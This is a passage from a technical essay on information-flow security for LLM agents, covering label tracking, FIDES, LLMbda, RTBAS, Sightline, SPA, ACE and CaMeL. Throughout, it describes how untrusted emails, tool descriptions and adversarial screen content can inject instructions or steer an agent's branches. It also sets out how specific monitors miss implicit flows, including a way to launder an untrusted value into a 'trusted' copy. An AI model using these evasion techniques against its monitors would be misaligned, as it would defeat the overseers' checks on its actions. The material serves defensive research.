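In one of their examples, a function takes two trusted numbers and returns their sum as trusted. The checker would still accept the function if a + b were changed to a − b, or even to a − a, because the result depends only on trusted inputs. In another, a class is supposed to store a file handle (the number a program uses to refer to an open file) and return it later. Instead, it subtracts the handle from itself and returns zero, and the checker accepts this too.

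Such errors do not harm confidentiality. Li and colleagues compare them to shredding a page of secrets, which only makes the secrets safer. A confidentiality checker can therefore accept a stranger's code if it passes the check, but an integrity checker has to treat everything that code returns as untrusted, even if the code passes.

Tracking implicit flows would not catch such errors either. If the planner swapped the two branches for invoice 4411, so that the agent paid when the email reported a delay, every label would stay the same. The strict approach therefore forbids the correct plan and the wrong one alike.

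Li and colleagues propose to strengthen integrity with data invariants. One chooses a test φ that a computer can carry out and that good data passes. A program f preserves the invariant if:

for all a: if φ(a) holds, then φ(f(a)) holds

A wrapper can enforce this at run time by testing the result of f and, if the test fails, substituting a safe value or stopping with an error. David Clark and David Wilson's 1987 model of commercial security similarly permits changes to important data only through procedures that someone has certified to preserve the invariants.

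Invariants strengthen the defenders' position. A system could track copied data and also limit outcomes, for instance by never letting payments to a supplier exceed its open invoices. This would stop a loop from paying one invoice 300 times. For invoice 4411, the invariant that matters is that the agent pays only for goods that have shipped. If the email is the only evidence of shipment, the system has to rely on it to check the invariant, so untrusted data still determines whether the agent pays. If the buyer's own warehouse records deliveries, the agent can check a similar rule against that trusted data and doesn't need the email.

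### Suppressed and delayed actions

Someone who blocks a payment does harm even though the ledger stays correct and no money goes to the wrong account. Security researchers usually class this harm under availability, which concerns whether a result arrives when people need it, rather than integrity, which concerns whether the result is right.

Li and colleagues also define noninterference for availability, which requires that changing the undependable inputs never affects the dependable outputs. Availability needs separate labels from integrity because a company's warehouse database may be accurate but often offline, while a dishonest supplier's mail server may run without interruption. A payment that waits for the database can be late even though it satisfies every integrity rule. Li and colleagues consider their definition too simple for real systems, where running times vary unpredictably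 and availability depends heavily on hardware and power supplies.

Whether a suppressed payment also violates integrity can depend on how the program fails to make it. *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (Askarov and Myers, 2011) defines an attacker's impact through trusted events, which are assignments to trusted variables and the end of the run. Payments can be counted as trusted events too. In the program that pays if the email reports shipment and otherwise simply ends, one email leads to a payment and another leads straight to the end of the run. The email therefore influences the trusted events, and the program violates the paper's condition for integrity.

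This program does not violate it:

```
while email.status = "delayed"
    do wait
pay(invoice_4411)
```

If the email says "delayed", the program waits forever. Askarov and Myers call this kind of attack, which only keeps the program from reaching a later step, a "pure availability attack". Their condition compares all the attacks that have produced the same trusted events so far and that lead to at least one more, and it requires the next event to be the same for all of them. An attack that makes the program hang produces no next event, so the comparison excludes it. Here the only possible next event is the payment, so the program satisfies the condition even though the email determines whether the supplier is ever paid.

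A guarantee that ignores hanging can leave open more than a single yes-or-no decision. In the next program, the email determines how often the agent pays:

```
paid := 0
repeat forever
    pay(courier, 12)
    paid := paid + 1
    while paid = email.parcels do wait
```

After each payment, the next can only be another 12 euros to the same courier, so the program satisfies the condition. But it hangs once the number of payments reaches the number in the email.

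A stricter guarantee would count hanging as an outcome, and a checker for it would have to reject programs that might wait indefinitely on untrusted data before a payment. A deadline ensures that the program finishes, but untrusted data can still select the action. If the agent waits 30 days for word of shipment and then puts the invoice on hold, the supplier's silence selects the hold. This is an ordinary implicit flow, and a strict checker will detect it. Somebody still has to decide what the agent should do when no word arrives, since holding the invoice favors the buyer and paying it favors the supplier.

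## Tool choice by a model that has read untrusted text

In an ordinary program, a checker can find the branches in the code and raise the program-counter label there. In an agent loop, the code does the same thing every time, and the most important branch is inside the language model. The model picks the tool using everything it has read so far, and nobody can reliably work out which message determined the choice. *Kairos* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents, calls tracking individual values through a model's inference an open problem. A cautious monitor must therefore treat any message in the context as one that may have determined any later call, so the context's label becomes the program-counter label.

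The name of the chosen tool doesn't show what caused the choice. If a forged email leads the model to write "pay", the word still comes from the developer's own list of tools. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats a tool name as untrusted if untrusted text caused the choice, even if every character of the name comes from a trusted registry. The paper's system also keeps a separate record of what influenced the call itself, including whether the agent makes, retries or batches it, and in what order. The email can have this influence without containing an injected instruction because, as *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* points out, an agent has to read data in order to decide.

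### The context label

The context label is the join of the labels of all messages the planner has read. Suppose the accounts agent handles invoice 4411 in an ordinary loop, where one model reads everything. The context grows like this:

| Added to the context | Label of the addition | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's system message | T | T |
| User's instruction about invoice 4411 | T | T |
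| Request to look up the invoice in the ledger | T | T |
| Ledger entry with payee and amount | T | T |
| Request to open the supplier's email | T | T |
| The email | U | U |
| Request to pay the invoice | U | U |

Each request gets the label that the context had when the model wrote the request. The monitor lets the model look up the ledger and open the email, but then refuses the payment because paying requires T, and it would do so even if the email were legitimate.

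In this loop the arguments of the payment are untrusted too. The model retypes the payee and the amount from the ledger entry, and the monitor cannot check whether the model copied them faithfully or took them from the email. Costa and colleagues therefore give the tool choice and every argument in such a loop the label on the model's response. A monitor that uses only this label cannot distinguish untrusted data that influenced the choice of tool from untrusted data that corrupted an argument.

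The label also stays high for longer than in an ordinary program, where a checker can restore the old program-counter label after a branch. An agent loop has no point where the label can be restored, because the email stays in the context and can influence every later call the model generates. If the user had also asked the agent to pay the office rent, the monitor would allow the payment before the agent opened the email and refuse it afterwards, even though the rent has nothing to do with the supplier.

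### Losing trust by reading

The context label works like Biba's low-water-mark policy, under which a program becomes less trusted when it reads less trusted data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explicitly applies this policy to language models. Whenever a model reads untrusted data, its privilege falls to that of the data's source. Labels in this system name the source, so the model may keep some privileges. An agent that had read the supplier's email could still do whatever the policy lets the supplier do, such as changing the supplier's own contact details, but could not pay anybody.

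Under Biba's policy, a program can regain trust only by starting again. This is easier for an agent, which can hand the email to a second agent with its own conversation. The second agent returns a labeled result, and the first agent's label stays unchanged. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, the second agent in *Language-Based Agent Control* may call tools, because the monitor restricts its calls once the agent has read untrusted data.

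A fresh conversation restores trust only if nothing untrusted carries over without its label. Many agents keep notes between sessions. If the accounts agent noted "supplier confirmed shipment" on Monday and trusted that note on Tuesday, the email would determine Tuesday's payment. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for agents, prevents this by giving any derived note the lowest authority among its inputs, which it identifies as Biba's rule. It must also deal with two problems that earlier labeled operating systems did not face: an untrusted model writes the derived data, and a restored checkpoint can bring back old state.

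### Hiding results in variables

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues designed, tries to keep the context trusted for as long as possible. It gives the choice of tool a label of its own, ℓ_f, and each argument a separate label. A consequential call may go ahead only if:

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

This is the general check above, with ℓ_f as the program-counter label and T as the requirement. Labeling the choice and the arguments separately is useful only if they can have different origins, which FIDES makes possible with variables.

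As in Willison's design, the model sees a name, such as `#read_emails_0.body`, in place of a hidden value. FIDES hides part of a tool's result only if that part's label would raise the context label, so the context label does not change. If the model uses the name as an argument in a later call, the software replaces the name with the stored value, which keeps its original label.

Suppose the user asks the agent to forward the supplier's email to the warehouse. The model writes a request to send `#read_emails_0.body` to the warehouse without having seen the body. The choice of tool and the recipient are trusted, but the message is untrusted. A policy can accept this combination for sending messages, where who chose the recipient matters most, and still require every part of a payment to be trusted.

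If a colleague's email is labeled T, the model sees it in full. Once the context is untrusted, there is no reason to hide further untrusted text that is equally public. The planner can also pass a hidden email to a quarantined model for a summary, which goes into a new variable. An instruction in the email might make the summary empty, but it cannot change where the agent sends the summary.

### Tasks that require selection

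Variables help as long as the planner can do its job without knowing what is in them. Costa and colleagues define this condition exactly. Let D be the set of states the stored data might be in when the task begins, and let S(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final answer, that complete the task from state d. The task is data-independent if one sequence works for every state:

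⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

Forwarding the email is data-independent because the same two calls work whatever the email contains. Summarizing it and sending the summary is also data-independent if a quarantined model writes the summary.

For invoice 4411, by contrast, only sequences with a payment complete the task if the email reports shipment, and only sequences with a hold complete it if the email reports a delay. No sequence completes the task in both cases, so the task is data-dependent. An agent that always completes a data-dependent task must make different calls, or give different answers, in different states. This is selection by the definition above if the states differ only in untrusted data and the calls that differ are consequential and have trusted arguments. A better planner cannot avoid this selection, because the user's request requires it.

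In some data-dependent tasks, untrusted data doesn't select a consequential action. If the user only wants to know whether the goods have shipped, the answer depends on the email but no consequential action does. If the agent looks up the delivery in the company's own warehouse records, the calls depend on trusted data, and the context stays trusted.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to check the last three emails for a proposed meeting and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The emails are hidden in a variable, so the planner can't determine whether to create the event. It can inspect the variable, but this puts the text into the context and raises the label to U, and a strict policy then blocks it from creating the event. FIDES can also obtain a yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model and reveal only that answer to the planner. Costa and colleagues acknowledge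 that the answer is still untrusted, so the call to create the event technically violates the strict policy unless somebody makes an exception for such short answers, which is a form of endorsement.

### A secrecy proof and an integrity check

FIDES comes with a proof of explicit secrecy, a confidentiality property that ignores implicit flows. Its policy for consequential actions also checks the label on the choice of tool, and the only purpose of that check is to catch an implicit flow. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the policy concerns integrity.

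For the proof, Costa and colleagues treat a run as a series of tool calls that changes stored data. They summarize these changes as a function g from the data before the run to the data after it. The run satisfies explicit secrecy if, whenever two starting states agree on all public data, applying g to both gives results that also agree on all public data. The definition uses the same g for both states, even though the agent might have made different calls, and so produced a different g, if the secrets had been different. Someone who watches which tools the agent calls may therefore still learn something about the secrets.

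The confidentiality policy has the same gap. It compares the label on the data in an outgoing call with the list of people who can read the channel, but does not check the label on the choice of tool. Suppose the agent reads a secret bank balance and sends a public web page to an outsider only if the balance is high. The call passes because the page is public, but the outsider learns something about the balance.

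The integrity policy includes ℓ_f, which closes this gap for payments. Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference for secrets because it would in effect forbid any tool that may write public data after any tool that may read secrets. Their integrity policy similarly forbids any consequential call after the model has read untrusted text. This ban is easier to accept because it applies only to consequential tools and because variables keep much of the untrusted text out of the context.

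If the model is deterministic, this check prevents the email from selecting any consequential call. The argument is separate from explicit secrecy and compares two runs with the same instruction and ledger but different emails. Until untrusted text enters the context, the model sees the same messages in both runs and makes the same calls. After that, the monitor refuses every consequential call, so both runs contain the same consequential calls.

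The argument fails if anything in the trusted context depends on outsiders. In their tests, Costa and colleagues stored each untrusted field of each email under its own name, so the model could see how many emails there were. If the user asks the agent to pay the courier 12 euros for every parcel notice in the inbox, anyone who can send a notice can add a payment. Preventing this requires labelling both the list of emails and the emails themselves as untrusted.

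In one of their banking tests, the user asked the agent to change the account password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the subject lines, but the model saw the amounts, judged a large transaction suspicious and changed the password in a context that was still trusted. Costa and colleagues note that this violated no policy. But the sender of a transfer chooses its amount, so with these labels a stranger could trigger a password change by sending enough money. The test setup labeled a field as untrusted only if one of the benchmark's planted instructions targeted it. That is a reasonable way to find fields that can carry an injection, but it misses fields like the amount, which can determine the model's choice.

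### Responses that run under their conversation's label

Garby and colleagues build the context label into LLMbda, their language for writing agents. A program in LLMbda has a current conversation with a model, and the conversation's label is the join of the labels of everything sent to it. The model may respond with code, which runs under the conversation's label. If a model that has read the supplier's email replies with code that pays an invoice, every step of that code, including the payment, runs under U.

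Two further commands isolate untrusted text. One, `fork`, copies the conversation, runs a piece of program on the copy, then discards the copy and keeps only the resulting value. The other, `clear`, empties the conversation. Together they do the work of a quarantined model, as in this program, adapted to simpler notation:

```
answer := fork (clear; ask("Have the goods shipped?", email))
if answer = "yes"
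    then flag_for_review(invoice_4411)
pay(rent)
```

Only the copy reads the email, so the main conversation stays trusted even though the copy's answer is untrusted. The program flags the invoice under an untrusted program-counter label, which a policy might well allow. The rent payment comes after the branch and runs under a trusted label, so it passes, whereas an ordinary agent loop would have refused it. If the program tried to pay invoice 4411 inside the branch, the payment tool's check would fail. Isolation therefore limits the email's influence to the steps that depend on the answer.

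FIDES and Willison's design fix the division between the two models in their architecture, while in LLMbda it can be set separately in each program. Garby and colleagues used this flexibility to build an agent that writes code and repairs it after errors. An error message may depend on untrusted data, which would make a repair based on it untrusted too. Their agent therefore tests its code on an artificial copy of its world, where all tool results are trusted, and runs the code on real data only if the test succeeds.

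LLMbda also handles messages that a program does not send. Consider a program that uses the same answer to decide what to tell the main conversation:

```
if answer = "no"
    then send("The supplier is late.")
if ask("Should we pay invoice 4411?") = "yes"
    then pay(invoice_4411)
```

If a monitor raised the main conversation's label only when the message about the delay arrived, the label would stay trusted when the answer is "yes", even though the email also determined that no message was sent. The skipped assignment in Denning and Denning's example causes the same problem. LLMbda refuses to send from an untrusted branch into a trusted conversation, so the run stops if the answer is "no".

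If the answer is "yes", however, the run continues with the main conversation still trusted, and the agent pays if the model recommends payment. Garby and colleagues' theorem permits the email to determine in this way whether the supplier gets the 2,400 euros, without any check failing in the run that pays.

### What the theorem guarantees

By the theorem, every LLMbda program satisfies the probabilistic form of noninterference, including programs that generate and run code. This form requires the two distributions over trusted results to be compatible. The probabilities in each may add up to less than 1, because some runs stop at a check or never finish. The two are compatible if some third distribution, also with a total of at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as either of them does.

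In the program above, suppose the model always recommends payment. With an email that reports shipment, the result is "paid" with probability 1. With an email that reports a delay, the run always stops without a result, so every result has probability 0. A distribution that gives "paid" probability 1 covers both cases, so they are compatible. If the run with the second email instead finished with the trusted result "held", a distribution covering both cases would need to give "paid" and "held" probability 1 each, a total of 2, and the program would violate the theorem. For programs that always finish, compatible distributions must be equal.

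Garby and colleagues prove the theorem using a second way to run any program, which skips a step as soon as that step's label becomes untrusted and substitutes a dummy value. It never reads untrusted data, so both starting points give the same distribution. It also finishes at least as often as the real program, so this distribution covers the real program's distributions from both starting points. The proof is machine-checked and needs no assumption about how the software turns the model's text into code.

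FIDES's guarantee covers one particular agent loop and omits control flow. Garby and colleagues note that they could introduce a similar omission in LLMbda by changing one rule so that a function's body no longer ran under the function's label. They consider explicit secrecy weakest in agents that generate code, where data can easily become control.

Allowing stopped runs can have a larger effect if something outside the language reacts to them. A single stopped run reveals or decides little, but an ordinary retry loop that restarts the agent after each refusal can repeat the effect many times. Garby and colleagues show how such a loop could leak a whole secret one bit at a time. An operator who restarts the accounts agent until the payment goes through would similarly give the supplier repeated attempts.

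The theorem also assumes that all data sources are part of the program, whereas a real agent's mail server and bank are not. It guarantees that labels spread correctly, but someone still has to label the email as untrusted and put a check in the payment tool. It covers integrity only for programs that don't use LLMbda's endorsement command.

### Attributing a call to some of its inputs

The context label treats every message as influencing every later call, which is often wrong. One remedy is to estimate which messages a call depends on and give the call only those messages' labels.

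RTBAS, an agent system by Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), makes this estimate before the model writes its next call. A screener marks the parts of the conversation that seem relevant, and RTBAS joins their labels. Zhong and colleagues liken the joined label to a program-counter label. RTBAS then blanks out every part whose label is higher than the joined label before the model chooses a tool. If the policy forbids the call under the joined label, RTBAS asks the user to confirm it.

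Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that judges relevance. The other feeds attention scores from a small open model to a trained classifier. Attention is the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. The classifier was right 81 percent of the time on test data.

RTBAS argues that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security, because the model never sees text that the screener has left out of the label. Mistakes would only cause needless confirmations or leave the model without information it needs. This holds for injected instructions but not for selection, because the screener's decision is itself a branch on untrusted data, and RTBAS gives it no label. Suppose the instruction is "pay invoice 4411 unless the supplier's email reports a problem". If the email looks like an advertisement, the screener may blank it out, and the model may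 find no problem and pay in a trusted context. If the email reports a damaged shipment, the screener keeps it, and the agent can't pay without asking the user.

The RTBAS tests didn't cover this case. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data of simulated banking, travel, chat and office agents. Across 629 combinations of task and attack, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, the agent's success at its real tasks fell by less than 1 percent with the judging model and by 3 percent with the attention screener. Without attacks, it fell by 10 and 7.4 percent, respectively. The tests skipped refused calls instead of asking a user, so the losses might be smaller in practice.

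A separate test of 37 tasks with private data better shows how often the screeners miss a dependency. Each screener failed to flag a needed use of private data in 4 of the tasks. The judging model raised false alarms in 3 tasks and the attention screener in 6. Zhong and colleagues think the attention screener may miss subtler dependencies.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the dependencies after the model has responded. They recorded calls to language models in programs from 2,103 groups of related code repositories, and found that 12 to 14 percent of the inputs did not reach the output. Their tool uses a trained classifier to predict, from the model's attention to each input, whether the output used that input. They set the classifier's threshold on labeled examples so that it misses at most a chosen share of the real dependencies. With a target of 1 percent, it missed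 about 1 percent and removed between 43.9 and 65.6 percent of the false dependencies, depending on the model. RTBAS's attention method, set to the same target, removed between 14.7 and 29.4 percent.

Xu and colleagues also tested Sightline on 120 tool-call turns from an agent under attack, with a target of 5 percent. It removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9 percent of the real dependencies. When they combined it with an integrity policy like FIDES's, none of 34 attack calls got through. With so few calls, however, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 8 percent.

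A missed dependency is more dangerous in Sightline than in RTBAS. RTBAS hides the text it classifies as irrelevant before the model chooses, while Sightline leaves the text in place and removes only its label. If the email caused the payment and Sightline misses this, the payment goes ahead as trusted. The limit on misses is also an average, and it assumes that new calls resemble the examples used to set the threshold. A supplier who wants to be paid early may write an atypical email and can try several versions.

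Xu and colleagues prove that an input can matter even when a model gives it little attention. In their example, the model gives an input about two billionths of its attention, but a different value in the same position would receive nearly all of it and reverse the output. They compare this to an implicit flow through a branch not taken. They found nothing so extreme in their data. In one of the models, every input that mattered received at least 1 percent of the attention of at least 11 of the 1,152 attention components. But the instruction "pay unless the email reports a problem" has the same structure as their example. A bland email may receive little attention when the model decides to pay, even though an honest report of a delay would have stopped the payment.

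## Branches inside plans written in advance

In an agent loop, the branch on the supplier's email happens inside the language model, where no checker can find it. A fixed plan moves that branch into a program. The planner reads the user's request and writes every tool call and condition before the agent opens any email. Ordinary software then runs the program. Girrens and Wang's SPA, for example, uses a deterministic interpreter that cannot add, remove or reorder steps.

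For invoice 4411, the plan might look like this:

```
1  invoice := look_up_invoice("4411")
2  email   := latest_email(invoice.supplier)
3  shipped := quarantined("Have the goods shipped, yes or no?", email)
4  if shipped = "yes"
5      then pay(invoice.payee, invoice.amount)
6      else hold("4411")
```

Suppose the email contains an injected order to send the company's ledger to a stranger. The order may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a value for `shipped`. No step in the plan sends the ledger anywhere, so the agent won't send it.

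FIDES's planner can't complete this task without information about the email's content. This planner never needs that information, because its plan includes a branch that covers both cases.

But the email still determines whether line 5 or line 6 runs. The plan limits the supplier to the paths that the planner wrote. A plan with b yes-or-no conditions and no loops has b + 1 paths if the conditions are nested, and 2ᵇ if they follow one another. The invoice plan has one condition and two paths, which differ by 2,400 euros.

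### What reaches the planner

All this assumes that the planner reads nothing untrusted before it writes the plan. It is easy to keep emails away from the planner, but it also needs to know which tools exist, and outsiders may have written the tools' descriptions. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the danger on an older agent system called IsolateGPT. A user asked for a taxi fare, and two installed apps could calculate it. One app's description contained an instruction to leave out the other app. The planner followed it, so untrusted text selected which tool would run before there was any plan to check.

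Li, Mallick and colleagues built ACE, which plans from the user's request alone. The planner invents the tools the plan needs, such as one that sends email, and writes the plan in terms of these abstract apps. A second step matches them to installed apps. It judges each pair of abstract and installed app separately, so an app's description can't get a rival rejected, but it can still get its own app chosen. In 2,000 trials on one benchmark, the attacker's app ran three times, each time because its description suited the task. Li, Mallick and colleagues don't count these as violations. SPA has a similar mode, but in its ordinary mode the planner reads the descriptions of the installed tools.

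Errors can also let untrusted data influence the planner. In CaMeL, an agent system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, the planner writes a program in a form of Python and tries again if the program fails. Garby and colleagues point out that this retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels, so each new attempt starts out as trusted, even if untrusted data caused the error that prompted it. CaMeL censors the error messages, which limits the information that reaches the planner but provides no formal guarantee. Even a blank message reveals that the last plan failed. Garby and colleagues also warn that an agent that gets stuck partway through a live run may repeat actions. If the first plan paid a courier and then failed on a badly formatted email, the next plan might pay the courier again, and the email's sender would have influenced how often the agent pays.

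SPA makes only one plan per request, but it keeps results for later requests. The planner sees what each stored result represents and its format, but not its value. SPA stores results only after a run succeeds, so an email that makes Monday's run fail also keeps an entry off the list that Tuesday's planner reads. The email therefore slightly influences Tuesday's plan, and no label records that influence.

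### SPA's check, step by step

Girrens and Wang kept SPA's plan language small so that a checker can find every dependency just by reading the plan. The language has six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, asking the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. An argument can be a constant, a variable, part of a variable, or a list or record built from these, but it can't contain a calculation. A condition makes one comparison or tests whether a value exists. The planner has to nest one branch inside another to express "and" or "or".

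The checker reads the plan from top to bottom before any tool runs. It keeps a label for each variable and a program-counter label, which starts as the label of the user's request, here T. Constants in the plan get that label too. At each tool call, it applies the general check to the program-counter label and the arguments, and rejects the plan if the call fails. Otherwise it gives the tool's output the combined label of the call, joined with a label that the deployer has assigned to that tool's output. The deployer's label is necessary because a tool can return untrusted data even when all its arguments are trusted, as the tool that opens the supplier's email does. For the invoice plan, the check goes like this:

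| Line | Program-counter label | Label of the data used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, look up the invoice | T | T | `invoice` gets T |
| 2, open the email | T | T | `email` gets U, the label for this tool's output |
| 3, ask the quarantined model | T | U | `shipped` gets U |
| 4, test the answer | T | U | program-counter label becomes U in both branches |
| 5, pay | U | T | U ⊔ T = U, but paying requires T, so the plan fails |

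Line 3 can't fail the check because the quarantined model has no effects outside the plan, so it has no requirement to meet. The checker stops at line 5.

If both branches contained only harmless actions, the check would continue after line 6 with the program-counter label back at T. This is safe for variables, because a variable created in a branch doesn't exist outside it.

Information can still leave a branch through a tool. Suppose a branch writes a note to a file, using a tool that accepts untrusted influence, and a later step reads the file with a tool whose output the deployer has labeled T. The email then determines a value that counts as trusted. The deployer is responsible for preventing this. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that SPA relies on correct tool policies, and that a wrong one can allow an unsafe plan to pass.

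The checker handles loops the same way as branches. It analyzes a loop's body only once, even if the loop might run 300 times, because no variable carries a value from one iteration to the next.

SPA is more lenient with messages to the user. If part of a message fails its check, SPA replaces that part with a marker and runs the rest of the plan. Girrens and Wang justify this by noting that a message triggers no outside action by itself.

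### Variables that change

ACE also checks its plans before running them, but it uses a restricted form of Python in which variables can be reassigned. For each branch, its checker adds the condition to the inputs of every statement inside.

Loops are harder, because a statement near the end can affect a call near the beginning of the next round:

```
more := true
repeat 2 times
    if more then pay(courier, 12)
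    more := email.more
```

Li, Mallick and colleagues give a similar example about leaking bank details. On a first reading, the payment depends only on the constant "true". But the last line makes `more` untrusted, so in the second round the email determines whether the courier gets another 12 euros. ACE's checker therefore goes over a loop repeatedly until no label changes, and finds this dependency on the second pass.

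The examples in *ACE* all concern secrets, but the same rule would protect payments if the operator labeled the payment app as accepting only trusted input. Li, Mallick and colleagues can't prove that their checker catches every forbidden flow, because Python's behavior is too complex to analyze formally. They suggest a purpose-built language as future work. SPA's plan language is purpose-built, but Girrens and Wang don't prove noninterference for it either.

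### The assignment that never ran

CaMeL runs its checks while the plan executes. According to Girrens and Wang, it tags each value with its origin and the people who may receive it, then checks these tags against a policy written for the tool. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some implicit flows because an interpreter follows only one branch at run time.

They demonstrate the flaw with a secret. The following version for integrity is derived from their description and doesn't appear in their paper:

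```
pay_it := true
if email.shipped = "no"
    then pay_it := false
if pay_it
    then pay(invoice_4411)
```

Suppose that whenever the interpreter executes an assignment inside a branch, it gives the assigned variable the condition's label. If the email reports a delay, `pay_it` becomes false and is correctly labeled untrusted, and the agent doesn't pay. If the email reports shipment, the assignment never runs, so `pay_it` stays true and keeps the label T, even though the email determined its value. The interpreter therefore treats the second condition as trusted, and the payment goes through.

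A planner could easily write this program by accident. Programmers often set a default and then change it if something turns out to be wrong.

With a second variable, the same flaw can copy an untrusted value completely. Let x be untrusted and either true or false:

```
a := true
b := true
if x then a := false
if a then b := false
```

If x is true, a becomes false, the last line does nothing, and b stays true. If x is false, a stays true and keeps its trusted label, so the last line sets b to false under a condition that looks trusted. In both cases b ends up labeled T and equal to x. Garby and colleagues note that a program can repeat CaMeL's leak freely. A program that repeats these four lines for each bit of an account number chosen by an attacker could produce a "trusted" copy of that number.

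The usual remedy, which Garby and colleagues trace to Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan, is to stop the run when an untrusted branch tries to change something trusted. LLMbda does this for conversations. In the four lines above, the rule ends the run whenever x is true, so the run can never finish with b true. The supplier can still influence whether the agent pays, as in LLMbda, but can't build up a long value this way, because the first forbidden assignment ends the run.

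Checking before the run avoids the problem. ACE's checker reads both branches, so it labels `pay_it` as untrusted whatever the email contains. In SPA, the planner can't write this program, because a branch can't change a variable that exists outside it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, confirms that its software inherits the flaw. The paper's security argument assumes that the software protects the channel that carries instructions. The argument still holds, but the current software may not meet that assumption when the interpreter misses a dependency.

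Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss an explicit flow. If a program inserts an untrusted value into fixed text, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. They attribute such surprises partly to CaMeL's rules being defined only in its Python code, which is hard to audit.

### Branch steering

Correct labels identify a condition as untrusted but don't stop the plan from running. If it runs, whoever controls the data can try to change how the condition turns out, and so which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) studies this branch steering in agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing.

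The planner in their system never sees the screen. It writes a plan that repeatedly asks a quarantined vision model what is there and compares the answer with something the planner expected, such as a cookie notice. The outcome determines the next branch. Since the planner can't look, it has to prepare for everything the screen might show, and its plans get long. Foerster and colleagues compared them with CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where the tools are ordinary functions such as "send email":

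| Average per plan | Lines of code | Tool calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 51.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Computer use, general instructions to the planner | 71.6 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| Computer use, instructions to observe and verify before acting | 213.3 | 41.1 | 39.7 |

With the instructions to observe and verify, which add the extra branches, one agent solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, up from 11. But each of those branches is a place where a false observation can change what the agent does next. About half of the steps in a computer-use plan are fallbacks that a given run doesn't use. By the formula above, a plan with 40 conditions and no loops has between 41 and about a trillion paths.

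AgentDojo plans have few branches that could depend on outside data. In 79.4 percent of their branches, the condition tests only values internal to the plan, which leaves an average of about 0.8 branches per plan that could depend on outside data. Girrens and Wang found that only 9 of the benchmark's 97 tasks have a condition that controls a later action, although 77 require the agent to choose something from a set. An agent could therefore do very well on AgentDojo even if untrusted data can easily steer it.

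An attacker has to guess what the plan looks like, and Foerster and colleagues assume one who knows the task and can roughly predict the plan. They consider this plausible because a website supports a limited number of tasks and planners tend to solve the same problem in similar ways. Detailed planning instructions make plans easier to guess, since almost every plan that uses a browser then handles cookie notices in the same way. On a scale where identical plans score 1, the detailed instructions raised the similarity between plans for the same task from 0.001 to 0.044. For AgentDojo, the similarity was 0.393.

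Foerster and colleagues demonstrated two attacks that used advertisements on otherwise legitimate pages. One made an advertisement look like a routine notice, which the plan had a step for dismissing. The other made small changes to an advertisement's image that caused the vision model to misread the screen. In both, the agent made a click that its plan allowed, but in a place that suited the attacker.

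Foerster and colleagues also tried to detect the attacks by comparing the vision model's answer with the web page's code and by asking a separate model. The comparison with the code caught a simple version of the disguised advertisement but missed one whose code was disguised too. The separate model couldn't reliably distinguish fake notices from real ones without also raising alarms on harmless pages. It missed the altered image even when they tuned it to put security far ahead of usefulness.

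These failures are not surprising, because a second check helps only if it uses different evidence. The image on the screen and the code behind it both come from a page that the attacker partly controls. Having two models read the same forged email about invoice 4411 would be no better.

The experiments reveal little about how well a label check would work, because Foerster and colleagues left out the data policies that CaMeL and FIDES normally include. A strict check would probably reject most of these plans, since nearly every action comes after a look at an untrusted page. It is also unclear which actions to protect, because the same click command can log a user in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on where it lands on the screen.

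The attacks also go beyond selecting a branch, because the vision model supplies the coordinates for the click, so untrusted data is in an argument as well as in a condition. They show that an attacker can deceive the component that evaluates a plan's conditions, but they don't measure how much damage an attacker can do through the choice of branch alone. Foerster and colleagues expect attacks to get harder as the plan gets more specific. Dismissing a notice takes a single false observation, while steering a plan for a bank transfer could take several consistent ones.

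### One influence, several names

Foerster and colleagues call branch steering a data-flow attack because they count the value that a condition tests as data. Denning and Denning would call the same influence an implicit flow. Both terms fit the invoice plan, since the first describes what the attacker tampers with and the second describes how the tampering reaches the payment. The email can't change line 4, but it changes which line runs next. Foerster and colleagues come close to the older view when they write that the vision model's answer "effectively becomes a control signal for branch selection".

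*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) also treats an untrusted choice of branch as a violation of data-flow integrity, but it defines that property by the outcome. When a run depends on untrusted data, the result must stay within what the user authorized. A false shipping report violates this if the user authorized payment once the goods have shipped, but not if the user authorized payment once the email says they have. Noninterference doesn't require interpreting the authorization. It fails in both cases, even if the supplier's report is true, because a different email would have led to a different action.

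The term "data-flow integrity" had almost the opposite meaning in Chaudhuri and colleagues' work on Windows Vista, where it ignores implicit flows. A forged email that triggers payment of invoice 4411 can therefore violate data-flow integrity under one paper's definition and comply with it under another's. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* applies the term only to the arguments of tool calls.

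A buyer or developer may take "control-flow integrity" to mean that outsiders can't influence which action runs, and "data-flow tracking" to mean that every use of untrusted data is tracked. Both terms can describe systems where this isn't true. Whether a system prevents untrusted data from selecting which action runs depends on what it checks before a call, and in particular on whether it takes into account the label of the condition that led to the call.

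### One branch for every tool

A plan can have complete control-flow integrity and still let a document choose the agent's actions. Suppose the supplier sends a file, and the user tells the accounts agent to follow the instructions in it. The planner doesn't know what the instructions are, but it can prepare for all of them:

```
steps := quarantined("List the instructions in this file.", file)
for each step in steps
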